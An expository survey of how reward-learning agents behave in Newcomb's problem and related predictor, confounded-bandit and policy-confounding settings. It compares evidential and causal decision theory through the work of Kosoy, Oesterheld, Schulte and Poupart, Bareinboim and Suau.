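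An obvious reason to group rounds with a full box and rounds with an empty box together is that the learner can't tell them apart when it has to choose. But the data don't determine whether to group them this way. A similar difficulty arises in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Situations rarely repeat exactly, so a learner has to apply the law of effect to general hypotheses about how to choose. To compare hypotheses fairly, it must test them on problems that are alike in all relevant aspects. The paper observes that a learner can achieve this in the long run by choosing at random which hypothesis to test, because each hypothesis then gets the same share of problems with any given property. But if a predictor foresees the random choice and fills the box accordingly, the randomisation doesn't give each hypothesis the same share of full boxes.

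The proof also assumes that the learner credits its reward to the action it took. It could instead credit the reward to its whole policy, and measure how well it did while following each policy. Both methods favour one-boxing when the predictor predicts the action actually taken. They can favour different choices when the environment responds to the policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that value-based learners in such environments can converge only to ratifiable policies.

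Finally, the frequencies have to be stable for each action separately; a high overall success rate isn't enough. A predictor that always guesses "one box" would be right 95% of the time against the learner above, which one-boxes on 95% of trials. But the opaque box would be full on every trial, so the learner's averages would move towards $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both. The learner would then switch to taking both, and the predictor's success rate would fall sharply.

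### Evolution and simulated robots

Natural selection also favours whatever has worked, without anyone working out why. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) puts Newcomb's problem into an evolutionary model, in which a population of predictors and a population of "predictees" meet in random pairs. The two types of predictee calculate expected utility differently. One type follows the Backtracking Principle, takes its own predictability into account, and one-boxes. The other follows the Disconnection Principle, ignores its predictability, and two-boxes. A predictor can observe a predictee's type and so predict its choice. As long as the predictees are predictable, evolution favours the backtrackers.

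This supports EDT less than it seems to, although it looks like the law of effect on a larger scale. Albert and Heiner's causal analysis of the model shows that the result needs no unusual causal assumptions. Selection in the model multiplies types, and the predictor observes an agent's type, so being a backtracker causes the predictor to fill the box. A causal decision theorist who could choose a type before the predictor looked would therefore also choose to be a backtracker. CDT and EDT disagree only about the later choice between boxes, after the prediction has been made.

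For learners that reinforce single actions, there is a small simulation study from 2016. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined a field of undersea oil wells in which two leaks start at once. A robot and a human in a small submarine are nearby, with no way to communicate. The robot can repair one leak or leave it, and its payoffs depend on a prediction about the human:

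| | Robot repairs | Robot doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: human repairs | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Prediction: human doesn't repair | −4,000 | −3,000 |

Not repairing is better by 1,000 in both rows, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. Now let p be the probability that the other party's choice matches the robot's. The conditional expected utilities are

E[U | repair] = −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p)

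E[U | don't repair] = −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

and they are equal at p = 0.75. Above that, EDT tells the robot to repair. CDT tells it not to at any value of p, if the robot's choice has no influence on the human.

Meyer and colleagues treated the problem as a bandit, meaning a repeated choice with no state to track. They ran two epsilon-greedy learners with ε = 0.1. One tracked each action's average payoff, and the other used SARSA with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. For comparison, a third agent calculated the expected utilities directly. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

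Both learners settled on leaving the leak when p was near zero and repairing it when p was high. Around p = 0.75, the SARSA learner chose more or less at random, while the learner that kept averages stayed closer to the calculated solution. Meyer and colleagues concluded that unmodified reinforcement learning ends up maximising conditional expected utility.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, the agents learned not to repair when each received only its own payoff, and learned to repair when both received the sum of the two payoffs. So they have no general tendency to cooperate. They repaired in the Newcomb version because the other party's choice there was correlated with their own.

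The experiment checks the arithmetic more than it tests anything uncertain. Meyer and colleagues set p by hand, so no predictor had to foresee what a learner would do. The simplest way to program such an environment is to let the learner act first and then draw a "prediction" that matches the action with probability p. In that simulation, the action would causally affect the payoff, so CDT would also recommend repairing. The learner would get the same data whether the prediction came before or after the action.

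### Evidential, or causal with the wrong causes

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, interprets the same behaviour differently in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy agrees that any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing in repeated Newcomb's problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", but thinks such learners look like causal decision theorists. Their models of the world contain links from past actions and observations to present observations, but nothing in the models causes the actions. The agent sets these to whatever it wants, as in CDT. The learner takes one box because it has come to believe that doing so causes the money to be there, even though the physical causal relationships are different.

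Finnveden replied that model-free learners, which estimate the value of actions without modelling the world, learn the EDT policy in most or all situations, and asked what was supposed to be causal about them.

Kosoy's learner can be described as either causal or evidential. Its graph has an arrow from the action to the contents of the box and no arrow into the action. In such a graph, E[U | do(a)] equals E[U | a], so the learner makes the same choice as an evidential learner that has no graph.

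It matters which description is right because CDT tells agents to act on their beliefs about what causes what. Someone who wrongly believes that bananas cause migraines follows CDT correctly by not eating them. If Kosoy is right, a reward learner that takes one box doesn't violate CDT but is wrong about the causal structure. The law-of-effect argument would then be an argument that learning from reward can't be trusted to find the causal quantity.

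Kosoy might not accept that the learner is wrong about anything. In the same comment, Kosoy calls the usual approach to decision theory confused because it assumes a causal model and then asks how to choose, when realistic agents have to learn everything they know. On this view, a type of world model is meaningful only when paired with an algorithm for learning models of that type. The learner has no observation that conflicts with the arrow in its graph, though a critic can still say that the arrow is physically false.

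Could anything tell the two kinds of learner apart? If the learner keeps only two averages, nothing could, because it has no beliefs about why the averages differ. A learner with a richer model might reveal the difference through what it expects in a situation it hasn't met. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a quantity that would help. They imagine a gambler who is about to play one slot machine and wonders how the other would have paid, which they write as

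E[Y with X set to 0 | X = 1]

where X = 1 is the machine the gambler feels inclined to play and Y is the winnings. They propose that the gambler compare the payoff of following the inclination with the payoff of going against it.

Suppose that a Newcomb player can register its inclination before acting and has always followed it, and that the predictor reads this inclination with 90% accuracy. If the player is inclined to take one box and does so, it wins $900,000 on average. If it has that inclination but takes both boxes, it wins $901,000 on average. A learner that believes in Kosoy's arrow expects only $101,000 from going against this inclination, so it would have to give up the arrow when it saw the result. A learner that only tallies what followed what has no record of such trials and so no definite expectation about them. After enough of these trials, both learners would have the same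 averages and behave alike. If the predictor reads the final choice instead, going against the inclination does bring in about $101,000, so this test doesn't refute the false arrow either.

These two learners may behave the same way even in a problem where EDT and CDT recommend different actions. Kosoy gives XOR blackmail as an example of a problem where CDT does well and EDT does badly. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter demanding money if either termites are about to infest the agent's house or the agent is going to pay, but not both. Suppose termites come in 1% of rounds and do $1,000,000 of damage, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. Among agents who receive a letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no effect on the termites. Refusing also costs less over all rounds,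 an average of $10,000 compared with $10,990, because agents who refuse receive far fewer letters.

A learner that averages its results over the rounds with letters will find that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, and it will pay. But so will a causal learner that has come to believe that paying prevents termites. Kosoy grants that this belief is false about physical causes yet consistent with everything the agent observes. (Kosoy's own remedy is to give learners deliberately incomplete models. In a later development of that approach, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working learner and found that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.)

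### When repetition changes the problem

Repeating Newcomb's problem can also give an agent ordinary causal reasons to take one box. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy about a predictor that is weaker than the agent and learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy answered that the agent would learn to one-box, since it would know that one-boxing for long enough causes the predictor to fill the box.

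This time the agent's belief is true. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, then taking one box costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 in the next round. An agent that discounts the next round by a factor γ should therefore take one box on causal grounds whenever γ is above 0.001. So learners that one-box against such a predictor don't give us evidence that they follow EDT rather than CDT.

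Demski then supposed that the agent discounts the future so steeply that the immediate $1,000 outweighs later rewards. Kosoy thought such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers to sacrifice the future for a short-term gain. Demski didn't think preferences explained the choice. If the predictor can study the agent beforehand and is likely to be right even in the first round, a one-boxer gets more in that round. A similar difficulty arises when the agent knows which round is the last. It has no future rewards to protect there, so it takes both boxes, and a competent predictor predicts this. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and the agent may lose the gains from one-boxing over many rounds.

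Kosoy replied by asking how the agent knows that the predictor is right in the first round. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it would then again learn a model in which one-boxing causes the predictor to cooperate. This is a good answer for an agent that starts without this knowledge. It doesn't settle the case Demski had in mind, in which the agent knows how the predictor works some other way, such as from the predictor's source code.

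The case for EDT needs a predictor that predicts each choice separately, without using earlier rounds. Kosoy notes that a perfect predictor requires either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random bits. If the predictor responds only to the probability of each choice, the agent will find this harder to discover from experience. If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, Kosoy expects the agent to converge to two-boxing, which considerably narrows the original claim about "any" reinforcement learner.

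### Who computes the reward

In all of these cases the reward is the agent's actual winnings. A designer could instead have an overseer score the agent's choices. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximise this score, where the overseer may be a human supervisor or a module attached to the agent. Paul Christiano had proposed such agents and called them approval-directed. Oesterheld uses them to model reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the overseer.

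The overseer wants the score to estimate U, the utility of how things turn out. After the agent takes action a, the overseer makes an observation o of the world, and may also have private information e about how to work out the score. An overseer who uses EDT gives the reward

r = E[U | e, a, o]

and one who uses CDT gives

r = E[U | e, do(a), o]

Once the agent has acted, defenders of both theories agree that ordinary conditioning gives the best estimate of the result. Even defenders of two-boxing who watch an agent take both boxes will expect it to leave with about $1,000. The causal formula may therefore seem a strange way to score a past action. But the agent will use the scores to decide what to do, so causal overseers who score accurately will teach it to make choices they consider bad. They have to choose between an accurate estimate and a well-behaved agent, and Oesterheld thinks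 they may reasonably prefer the agent.

The agent has its own decision theory, because it can maximise either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]. Which rule determines the agent's actions, its own or the overseer's, depends on what the overseer can see.

Suppose first that the overseer counts the money. The observation o then says so much about U that the action adds nothing further, and the two formulas give the same reward:

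E[U | e, a, o] = E[U | e, do(a), o] = E[U | e, o]

An agent that follows EDT averages this reward over what the overseer might see, given the news that it took a:

E[R | a] = Σ P(e, o | a) E[U | e, a, o] = E[U | a]

The last step is the law of total expectation, which says that the average of one's future estimates must equal one's present estimate. An agent that follows CDT uses the probabilities under an intervention instead:

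E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(e, o | do(a)) E[U | e, do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

So when the overseer sees the payoff, the agent's rule governs and the overseer's makes no difference.

Now suppose that the overseer sees only which action the agent took. In Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem for this case, somebody invests the winnings covertly in the agent's goals, and the overseer never finds out how much there was. Another example is a choice that is correlated with the choices of agents in some distant part of the world. The observation o now adds nothing to the action. If the overseer uses CDT and the agent uses EDT, then

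E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) E[U | e, do(a)]

In the model, the overseer's private information e is independent of the action, so P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)) both equal P(e). The sum is therefore E[U | do(a)], and the agent behaves causally although it maximises reward by the evidential rule. If the overseer uses EDT, the same steps give E[U | a]. When the overseer looks only at the action, the action and the reward have no common cause, so E[R | do(a)] equals E[R | a]. An agent that uses CDT therefore behaves the same way as one that uses EDT, and the overseer's decision rule determines what both agents do.

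For Newcomb's problem the eight combinations come out as follows:

| Agent's rule | Overseer's rule | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and leaves the question of which rule existing learning algorithms follow to later research. If the law-of-effect argument is correct, a learner that keeps averages belongs in the top two rows, because its average score for each action approaches E[R | a]. Suppose such a learner has a causal overseer who sees only the action and believes the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full. The overseer always awards 500,000 points for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both, so after one trial of each action,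 the learner always takes both. If the overseer had counted the money instead, the same learner would have settled on one box.

This gets causal behaviour out of a learner that only tallies rewards, but the learner hasn't discovered anything about causes. The overseer had to know already that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, and had to do the causal calculation for the learner.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* lists it as an advantage of approval-directed designs that their builders needn't commit to a particular formulation of decision theory. According to Oesterheld, designers can leave such questions to the overseer only if the overseer assigns the reward before making new observations of the world, which makes the reward less accurate and may slow down learning. Oesterheld reads Christiano as considering it crucial that the overseer judges the action without observing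 its consequences. If the overseer looks at both the action and its consequences, the designers have to make the agent's decision rule and the overseer's agree.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner trained by a causal overseer would still come to favor one-boxing if even a small fraction of its rewards were its actual winnings. Suppose the overseer scores by the action alone on most trials but awards the actual winnings on the remaining fraction q, and the learner can't tell which trials are which. The learner's average reward is then 900,000q + 500,000(1 − q) for taking one box and 101,000q + 501,000(1 − q) for taking both. One-boxing has the higher average when q is greater than 1 in 800.

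## The case that an agent's own trials work as experiments

In Newcomb's problem, a learner's averages differ from the causal quantities because something the learner doesn't record influences both its choice and what is in the box. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that this shouldn't happen to an agent that learns online, meaning from its own actions as it takes them. Such an agent knows what made it act, so no unrecorded factor can influence both the action and the reward. If they are right, E[U | a] equals E[U | do(a)] once the agent accounts for what it observed, and an agent that goes by its averages follows both CDT and EDT.

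Schulte and Poupart suspect that many reinforcement learning researchers already believe something like this, and they try to specify the conditions under which it is true.

### When seeing an action is as good as setting it

People who visit the doctor are more often ill than people who don't, because illness causes the visits. Making somebody visit the doctor doesn't make them ill. In a reinforcement learner's record, the reward can't have caused the action in this way, because it comes after the action. But a confounder could still produce a correlation by affecting both the action and the reward.

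Schulte and Poupart prove that conditioning on all the direct causes of an action removes this worry. Let x be the values of the variables the learner conditions on, including every direct cause of the action. Let y be the outcome and w the values of everything else in the causal graph.

1. The truncated product for do(a) leaves out only the action's factor, P(a | parents). So P(w, y, x, a) = P(a | parents) P(w, y, x | do(a)).
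2. Add up both sides over all values of w. Since x already fixes the action's parents, P(a | parents) is the same number in every term and comes out of the sum: P(y, x, a) = P(a | parents) P(y, x | do(a)).
3. Add up over y as well: P(x, a) = P(a | parents) P(x | do(a)).
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3. The action's factor cancels, which leaves P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, do(a)).
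5. Multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add up: E[U | x, a] = E[U | x, do(a)].

Like Huber's formula, this works only if the agent sometimes takes action a in circumstances x, since otherwise step 4 divides by zero. Schulte and Poupart therefore also prove a version in which the action has one unrecorded cause that influences nothing else. The random number an epsilon-greedy learner draws to explore would normally be such a cause.

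The running example is a hockey player. The player is healthy or injured, close to the goal or far from it, and faces a goalie who is fit or unfit, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and scores only by shooting while healthy, from close range, against an unfit goalie. A healthy player near the goal scores with probability 1/2, whether the player decides to shoot or somebody else makes the player shoot.

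A coach who can see where the player is but doesn't know about injuries notices that half of all close-range shots go in. But if the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of a goal is only 1/4, because half of the players are injured, whereas those who shot of their own accord were all healthy. If the player near the goal had already decided not to shoot, the chance is zero, because that player must be injured.

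### Learning from somebody else's record

The player and the coach observe different things. Schulte and Poupart call a learning problem observation-equivalent if the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned use the same observations. An online learner meets this condition automatically because it produced the data itself. The condition still holds if the learner stores old experience and trains on it later, or explores with an epsilon-greedy rule, since its earlier policies all used the same observations.

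Learning from other agents' records can violate the condition. In an example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, a driver brakes when they see the tail light of the car in front. A program learns to drive from drone footage that shows the cars' positions but not their tail lights. The tail light affects whether the driver brakes, and the event it signals affects whether there is a crash. The program could find that crashes are more common after braking and learn to brake less.

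On this account, an agent can safely learn from other people's records if everybody can see everything. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which began its training on games between masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program saw the same board as the players. But a master's skill, which the board doesn't show, influences both the choice of move and who wins. A learner that judged moves by the final result could credit a move for wins that were due to the skill of the people who tend to play it.

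An online learner can't answer one kind of causal question from conditional probabilities. Suppose the hockey player shoots and scores, then wonders whether another shot in the same circumstances would also have gone in. The goal shows that the goalie was unfit, so the answer is yes with probability 1, though the average probability is 1/2. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight question, and answering it takes a model of how hidden conditions produce outcomes. The case for two-boxing relies on a hindsight question. Somebody who took one box and found the million would have received $1,001,000 by taking both, given what was in the boxes.

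### Does an agent know why it acted?

The argument depends on the premise that an agent is "transparent to itself". Schulte and Poupart admit that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions. They think a computer program is different, because its interface defines its possible inputs, and those inputs cause its outputs.

But a program's output also depends on its trained weights. If a predictor has a copy of the program, those weights are a common cause of the choice and the reward. Ordinary learners don't condition on their weights. A learner that keeps one average reward for each action pools trials from every stage of its training, even though its weights changed between stages.

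Suppose a learner recorded its whole policy on each trial and compared only trials with the same policy. If the policy always takes one box, the learner has no two-boxing trials to compare. If the policy randomises and the predictor responds only to its probabilities, then under any one policy the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner takes. Taking both boxes then yields exactly $1,000 more on average, so the learner arrives at CDT's answer.

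A predictor that foresees the realised action is harder to handle. It must know how the random draw will come out, so the draw also influences what is in the box. To satisfy the lemma, the learner would have to condition on the draw as well. But the policy and the draw together determine the action, so no variation would be left to learn from. Schulte and Poupart's theorem is correct but doesn't help the learner here, because in their causal model of a learning problem, the agent's policy and random numbers affect the environment only through the action.

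### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used much the same idea in the early 1980s to defend EDT. They wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes, and argued that it does for an agent that knows its own state of mind. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the defence with a tickle in the little finger, which the agent feels if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. An agent that has noticed whether it feels the tickle learns nothing more about the box from its choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

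Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Eells argued that a self-aware agent always has a substitute, because whatever makes a rational agent take one box must do so by giving it certain beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these beliefs and desires, it learns nothing more about their cause from its choice. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle. In the terms of the lemma, the beliefs and desires are the action's parents, and the agent conditions on them.

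Jeffrey placed this self-knowledge at the end of deliberation, when the agent's final beliefs and preferences are settled. Skyrms tested the idea with a mathematical model of deliberation. EDT favours one box as long as the difference between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing is more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. With a 90% predictor, this difference starts at 0.8. In Skyrms's model, the agent raises its probability of taking whichever option EDT currently favours, and the difference closes as the agent becomes sure of what it will do.

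An agent that starts out undecided leans towards one-boxing. As it becomes more confident of one-boxing, the gap shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two options tie, and deliberation stops with the agent almost certain to take one box. An agent ends up two-boxing only if it was nearly certain of two-boxing at the start. So self-knowledge of this kind doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

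In Skyrms's model the gap depends only on how sure the agent is of its choice, so it stops closing when the options tie. Huttegger changes this one assumption and lets the gap keep closing for as long as the agent deliberates. He sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking when the options tie, because it may have more to learn about its own inclinations as long as its choice is still evidence about the box. The undecided agent leans towards one-boxing at first, starts to lean towards two-boxing once the gap falls below 0.001, and finally becomes certain that it will take both boxes. With one further assumption, it also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

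The result holds only if self-examination can close the gap. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. He says such an agent lacks integrity, meaning that something other than its beliefs, desires and the decision rule it endorses influences its actions. Lewis had objected that decision theory should also advise agents without full self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires agents to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, and that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories.

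The tickle defence concerns deliberation, and it is harder to apply to a record of trials. A learner would have to store its beliefs and desires along with each action and reward, and compare trials in which those beliefs and desires were the same. But an agent with integrity, in Huttegger's sense, always does the same thing given the same beliefs and desires, unless its options are tied. So the better the stored beliefs and desires explain its choices, the fewer trials there are in which it took different actions with the same beliefs and desires. Schulte and Poupart's agent avoids this problem by exploring at random, provided nothing in its environment can predict the random draws.

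### A casino that reads its customers

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe an agent that isn't transparent to itself. A casino has found that two things together predict which of two slot machines a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this about themselves. Each factor is present half the time, independently of the other. The casino installs machines that detect both factors and set the chance of winning accordingly:

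| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |

In every column the gambler is drawn to the worse machine. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors recruit gamblers at random and pay each to play a randomly chosen machine. They find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time, and the casino passes.

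Neither figure gives a reason to prefer one machine to the other. Bareinboim and colleagues ran several standard learning algorithms on the problem, and none did better than tossing a coin. Yet a gambler can win 45% of the time by always playing the other machine. The two published rates are enough to work this out. Half of the people whom the inspectors sent to machine 2 were inclined to play it anyway, and they won 15% of the time. Let z be the win rate of the other half, who were inclined towards machine 1:

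0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z

so z = 0.45. The same calculation works for machine 1. The criterion of Bareinboim and colleagues, which also applies to a Newcomb player that can register its inclination, is to choose the action x that maximises

E[Y_x | intent = x′]

where Y_x is what the agent would win by taking x, and x′ is its inclination. With more than two actions, the two published rates no longer settle the answer. The agent must then interrupt itself just before it acts, note its intention, and sometimes do something else at random.

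Their simulations used Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability distribution over each machine's win rate, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the higher draw. They compared a standard version with one that kept separate estimates for each inclination. A third, "causal" version also began with the gamblers' observed win rates as its estimates for following an inclination, and leaned more heavily towards whichever option was ahead. Each played 1,000 rounds of 1,000 trials. Regret here is the loss compared with a player who could see both hidden factors:

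| Version | Average regret, casino above | Average regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Separate estimates for each inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the second casino, machine 1 wins more often among gamblers who follow their inclinations (40% against 15%), but machine 2 wins slightly more often among gamblers assigned a machine at random (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is again to go against one's inclination.

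Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination. This is to be expected from Schulte and Poupart's lemma, because drink and lights affect the choice only through the inclination. An algorithm that records the inclination still only counts what followed what, with one more variable in its record.

The standard algorithm's trials were experiments. It chose machines without regard to drink or lights, so its averages approached 30%, the correct value of E[Y | do(x)] for both machines. The gamblers' own record, at 15%, underestimates that value. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), also describe standard algorithms as optimising the interventional quantity, and say that the intent-based criterion does better. The algorithm estimated the right quantity for an agent that knows nothing about its inclination, but it discarded information that an agent could have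 used.

Lee and Bareinboim also give a small example in which intervening lowers the reward. A hidden coin comes up 0 or 1, and a variable X always takes the opposite value unless someone intervenes. The reward is 1 when X and the coin differ and 0 otherwise. Leaving X alone therefore earns 1 every time, while setting it to either value earns 0.5 on average, because X then no longer depends on the coin.

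Schulte and Poupart doubt that a program would be in the gambler's position. They prove that if an agent has recorded every cause that its action shares with the outcome, its intended action gives it no further information about the rewards the alternatives would bring. On their view, a program that reacted to drink and blinking lights would have to receive them as inputs, and could then condition on them. This is a good reply for a program whose learning component receives everything its acting component does. It is weaker for an agent made of several parts, where the part that proposes actions may react to details that never reach the part that keeps the averages, which would put the agent in the coach's position with respect to itself.

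Researchers have continued to develop the intent-based approach. The 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning by Bareinboim and colleagues defines policies that take the agent's intended action as an input, and gives a way to learn them by randomising after the intention has formed. It also studies a trade-off between choosing the best action and preserving the agent's autonomy. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, ask which of these policies an agent could carry out. They require a list of the agent's experimental capabilities, because one can write down the expected reward of a counterfactual action that no experiment could produce. Their algorithms discard redundant or inferior options while keeping at least one of the best.

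### Pearl's students

An agent may change its intention by conditioning on it. Pearl described this difficulty in 2010, in his paradox of inevitable regret. In his example, researchers randomly assign 100 students to each of two schools and let another 200 choose for themselves, with 100 choosing each school. All the students who chose their school fail the final exam, while half of those assigned at random pass. One possible explanation is that school A neglects mathematics, school B neglects history, and the exam requires both. Students who choose a school by their strengths then never have to study the subject they are bad at.

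Joe is about to choose school A. According to the data, he will fail there. Half of the students assigned to B would have chosen B anyway, and those students must have failed, so all the passes at B came from students who would have chosen A. Joe would therefore certainly pass at B. He decides to go to B, but that makes him a student who chooses B, and all of those students fail too. By the same reasoning, he switches back to A. Tossing a coin would at least give him a 50% chance of passing.

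Pearl resolves the paradox by asking whether Joe still resembles the students in the study, who chose without seeing the data. If Joe takes the data seriously enough to worry, he no longer chooses the way those students did, and their failure rates no longer apply to him. If he dismisses the data because he thinks he is special, he does resemble the students and will probably fail. Pearl advises Joe to switch when he is about to choose A, but says we don't know whether he should switch again after thinking through the whole paradox.

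So for an agent that conditions on its intent, "intent" has to refer to the same stage of decision-making in the data and in the choice. Joe's first inclination is evidence about his strengths. His later inclination to choose B came from reading a study, so it isn't evidence that he is good at whatever B-choosers are good at. If he switches once, based on his first inclination, and then stops, there is no loop. The simulated gamblers never face this problem because a fixed formula sets their inclination on every trial, whatever they have learned.

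A real learner's inclinations change with training. Suppose a gambler trains until its first impulse is always towards the machine it used to avoid. If it still follows the old rule and goes against its impulse, it will win 15% of the time instead of 45%. It would have to keep relearning what its inclinations mean for as long as training kept changing them.

### When habits distort what a learner sees

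Training can also change what an agent can infer from its observations. An agent with many inputs usually learns to ignore some of them, and it may ignore one that matters because its own habits make that input seem redundant. Suau and two co-authors named this policy confounding in 2024. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates it with a small simulated world called Key2Door.

Key2Door is a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent sees its location and whether it has the key. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 for each step. In training it always starts at location 2, so the best policy is to go back for the key and then walk to the door. An agent that does this always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, so it can ignore whether it has the key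 there and keep walking. If an experimenter then starts it at location 6 without the key, it walks to the door and gets nothing.

Suau defines the problem with Pearl's notation. Let Φ(s) be the compressed state, meaning the part of the full state s that the agent still uses. A policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward when the agent reaches the compressed state by following its policy. On the right, somebody puts the agent in that compressed state, and the ignored variables can have any value. In Key2Door, moving right from location 6 pays 1 on the left side and either 1 or 0 on the right.

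The do() in this definition applies to the state, whereas in CDT's formula it applies to the action. At location 6, an agent that ignores the key moves right or left regardless of whether it has the key. Its action and its reward have no common cause at that step, so its average correctly measures the effect of moving right across the visits it usually makes. But the agent hasn't experimented with how it gets to location 6. Although Schulte and Poupart's lemma still applies to the full observation, which includes the key, a learner that ignores the key doesn't condition on the full observation.

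The distortion grows as the agent improves. Suau calculated how often an agent has the key at location 6 when it takes the best action with various probabilities. He also calculated the advantage of moving right, which is the value of that action minus the average value of being at that location:

| Probability of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
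|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random usually has the key when it gets that far, and a good agent almost never sees what happens without it.

Suau compared two ways of training a policy directly. One strengthens each action in proportion to its Q-value, which for moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. Since the learner has the key in nearly all the trials at location 6, this method strongly and constantly reinforces moving right. The other method uses the advantage instead, so the reinforcement from the common case shrinks almost to nothing, as the table shows, while the rare failure has a large effect.

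In three small simulated worlds, agents trained on Q-values did poorly when an experimenter forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on advantages did well on and off those paths. The benefit of training on advantages disappeared in one of the worlds, Key2Door, when Suau rescaled the advantages within each batch of training data. Most implementations of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, do this by default. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in two of the three worlds. Suau warns that these worlds were built to expose the problem, and that training on advantages doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the true causes.

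Key2Door has no predictor, and the agent can see everything relevant. Even so, an average that the agent has estimated correctly may hold only for the policy it was following at the time. When the key is left out of the agent's state, going right from location 6 is rewarded on about 83% of trials for an agent that moves at random, but almost always for a well-trained one.

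## What reward learners do when the environment predicts their policy

Two arguments about learning agents give opposite answers in Newcomb's problem because they apply to different predictors. The first is that learning from reward leads to evidential decision theory (EDT). It applies when the predictor foresees the action the agent actually takes, since one-boxing then has the higher average reward. The second is that an agent's own trials are experiments. It applies when the predictor knows only the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action. Under any fixed policy, two-boxing then earns more on average.

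Bell and colleagues think that a predictor of the policy is more realistic for AI systems than a predictor of the action. A program can at least act pseudorandomly, but anyone with its source code can predict the probabilities of its actions. If these are hard to work out from the code, one can estimate them by running the program many times. A predictor that foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy creates no new difficulty for reinforcement learning theory, because the action then determines the probability of each reward.

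### Rewards that depend on the policy

Suppose a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat the car the same way every day. The careful days have fewer accidents, which is worth the extra travel time. A company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars take few risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it didn't test how other drivers would respond to a car they knew was always careful.

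To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomb-like decision process. It has states, actions and a discount factor, like an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but the next state and the reward can depend directly on the policy π:

next state = T(s, a, π), reward = R(s, a, s′, π)

T and R are also defined for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what reward an agent with policy π would get for taking one. The process is continuous if small changes in the policy make only small changes to T and R. Other agents in the environment needn't respond rationally, unlike those in most game theory models.

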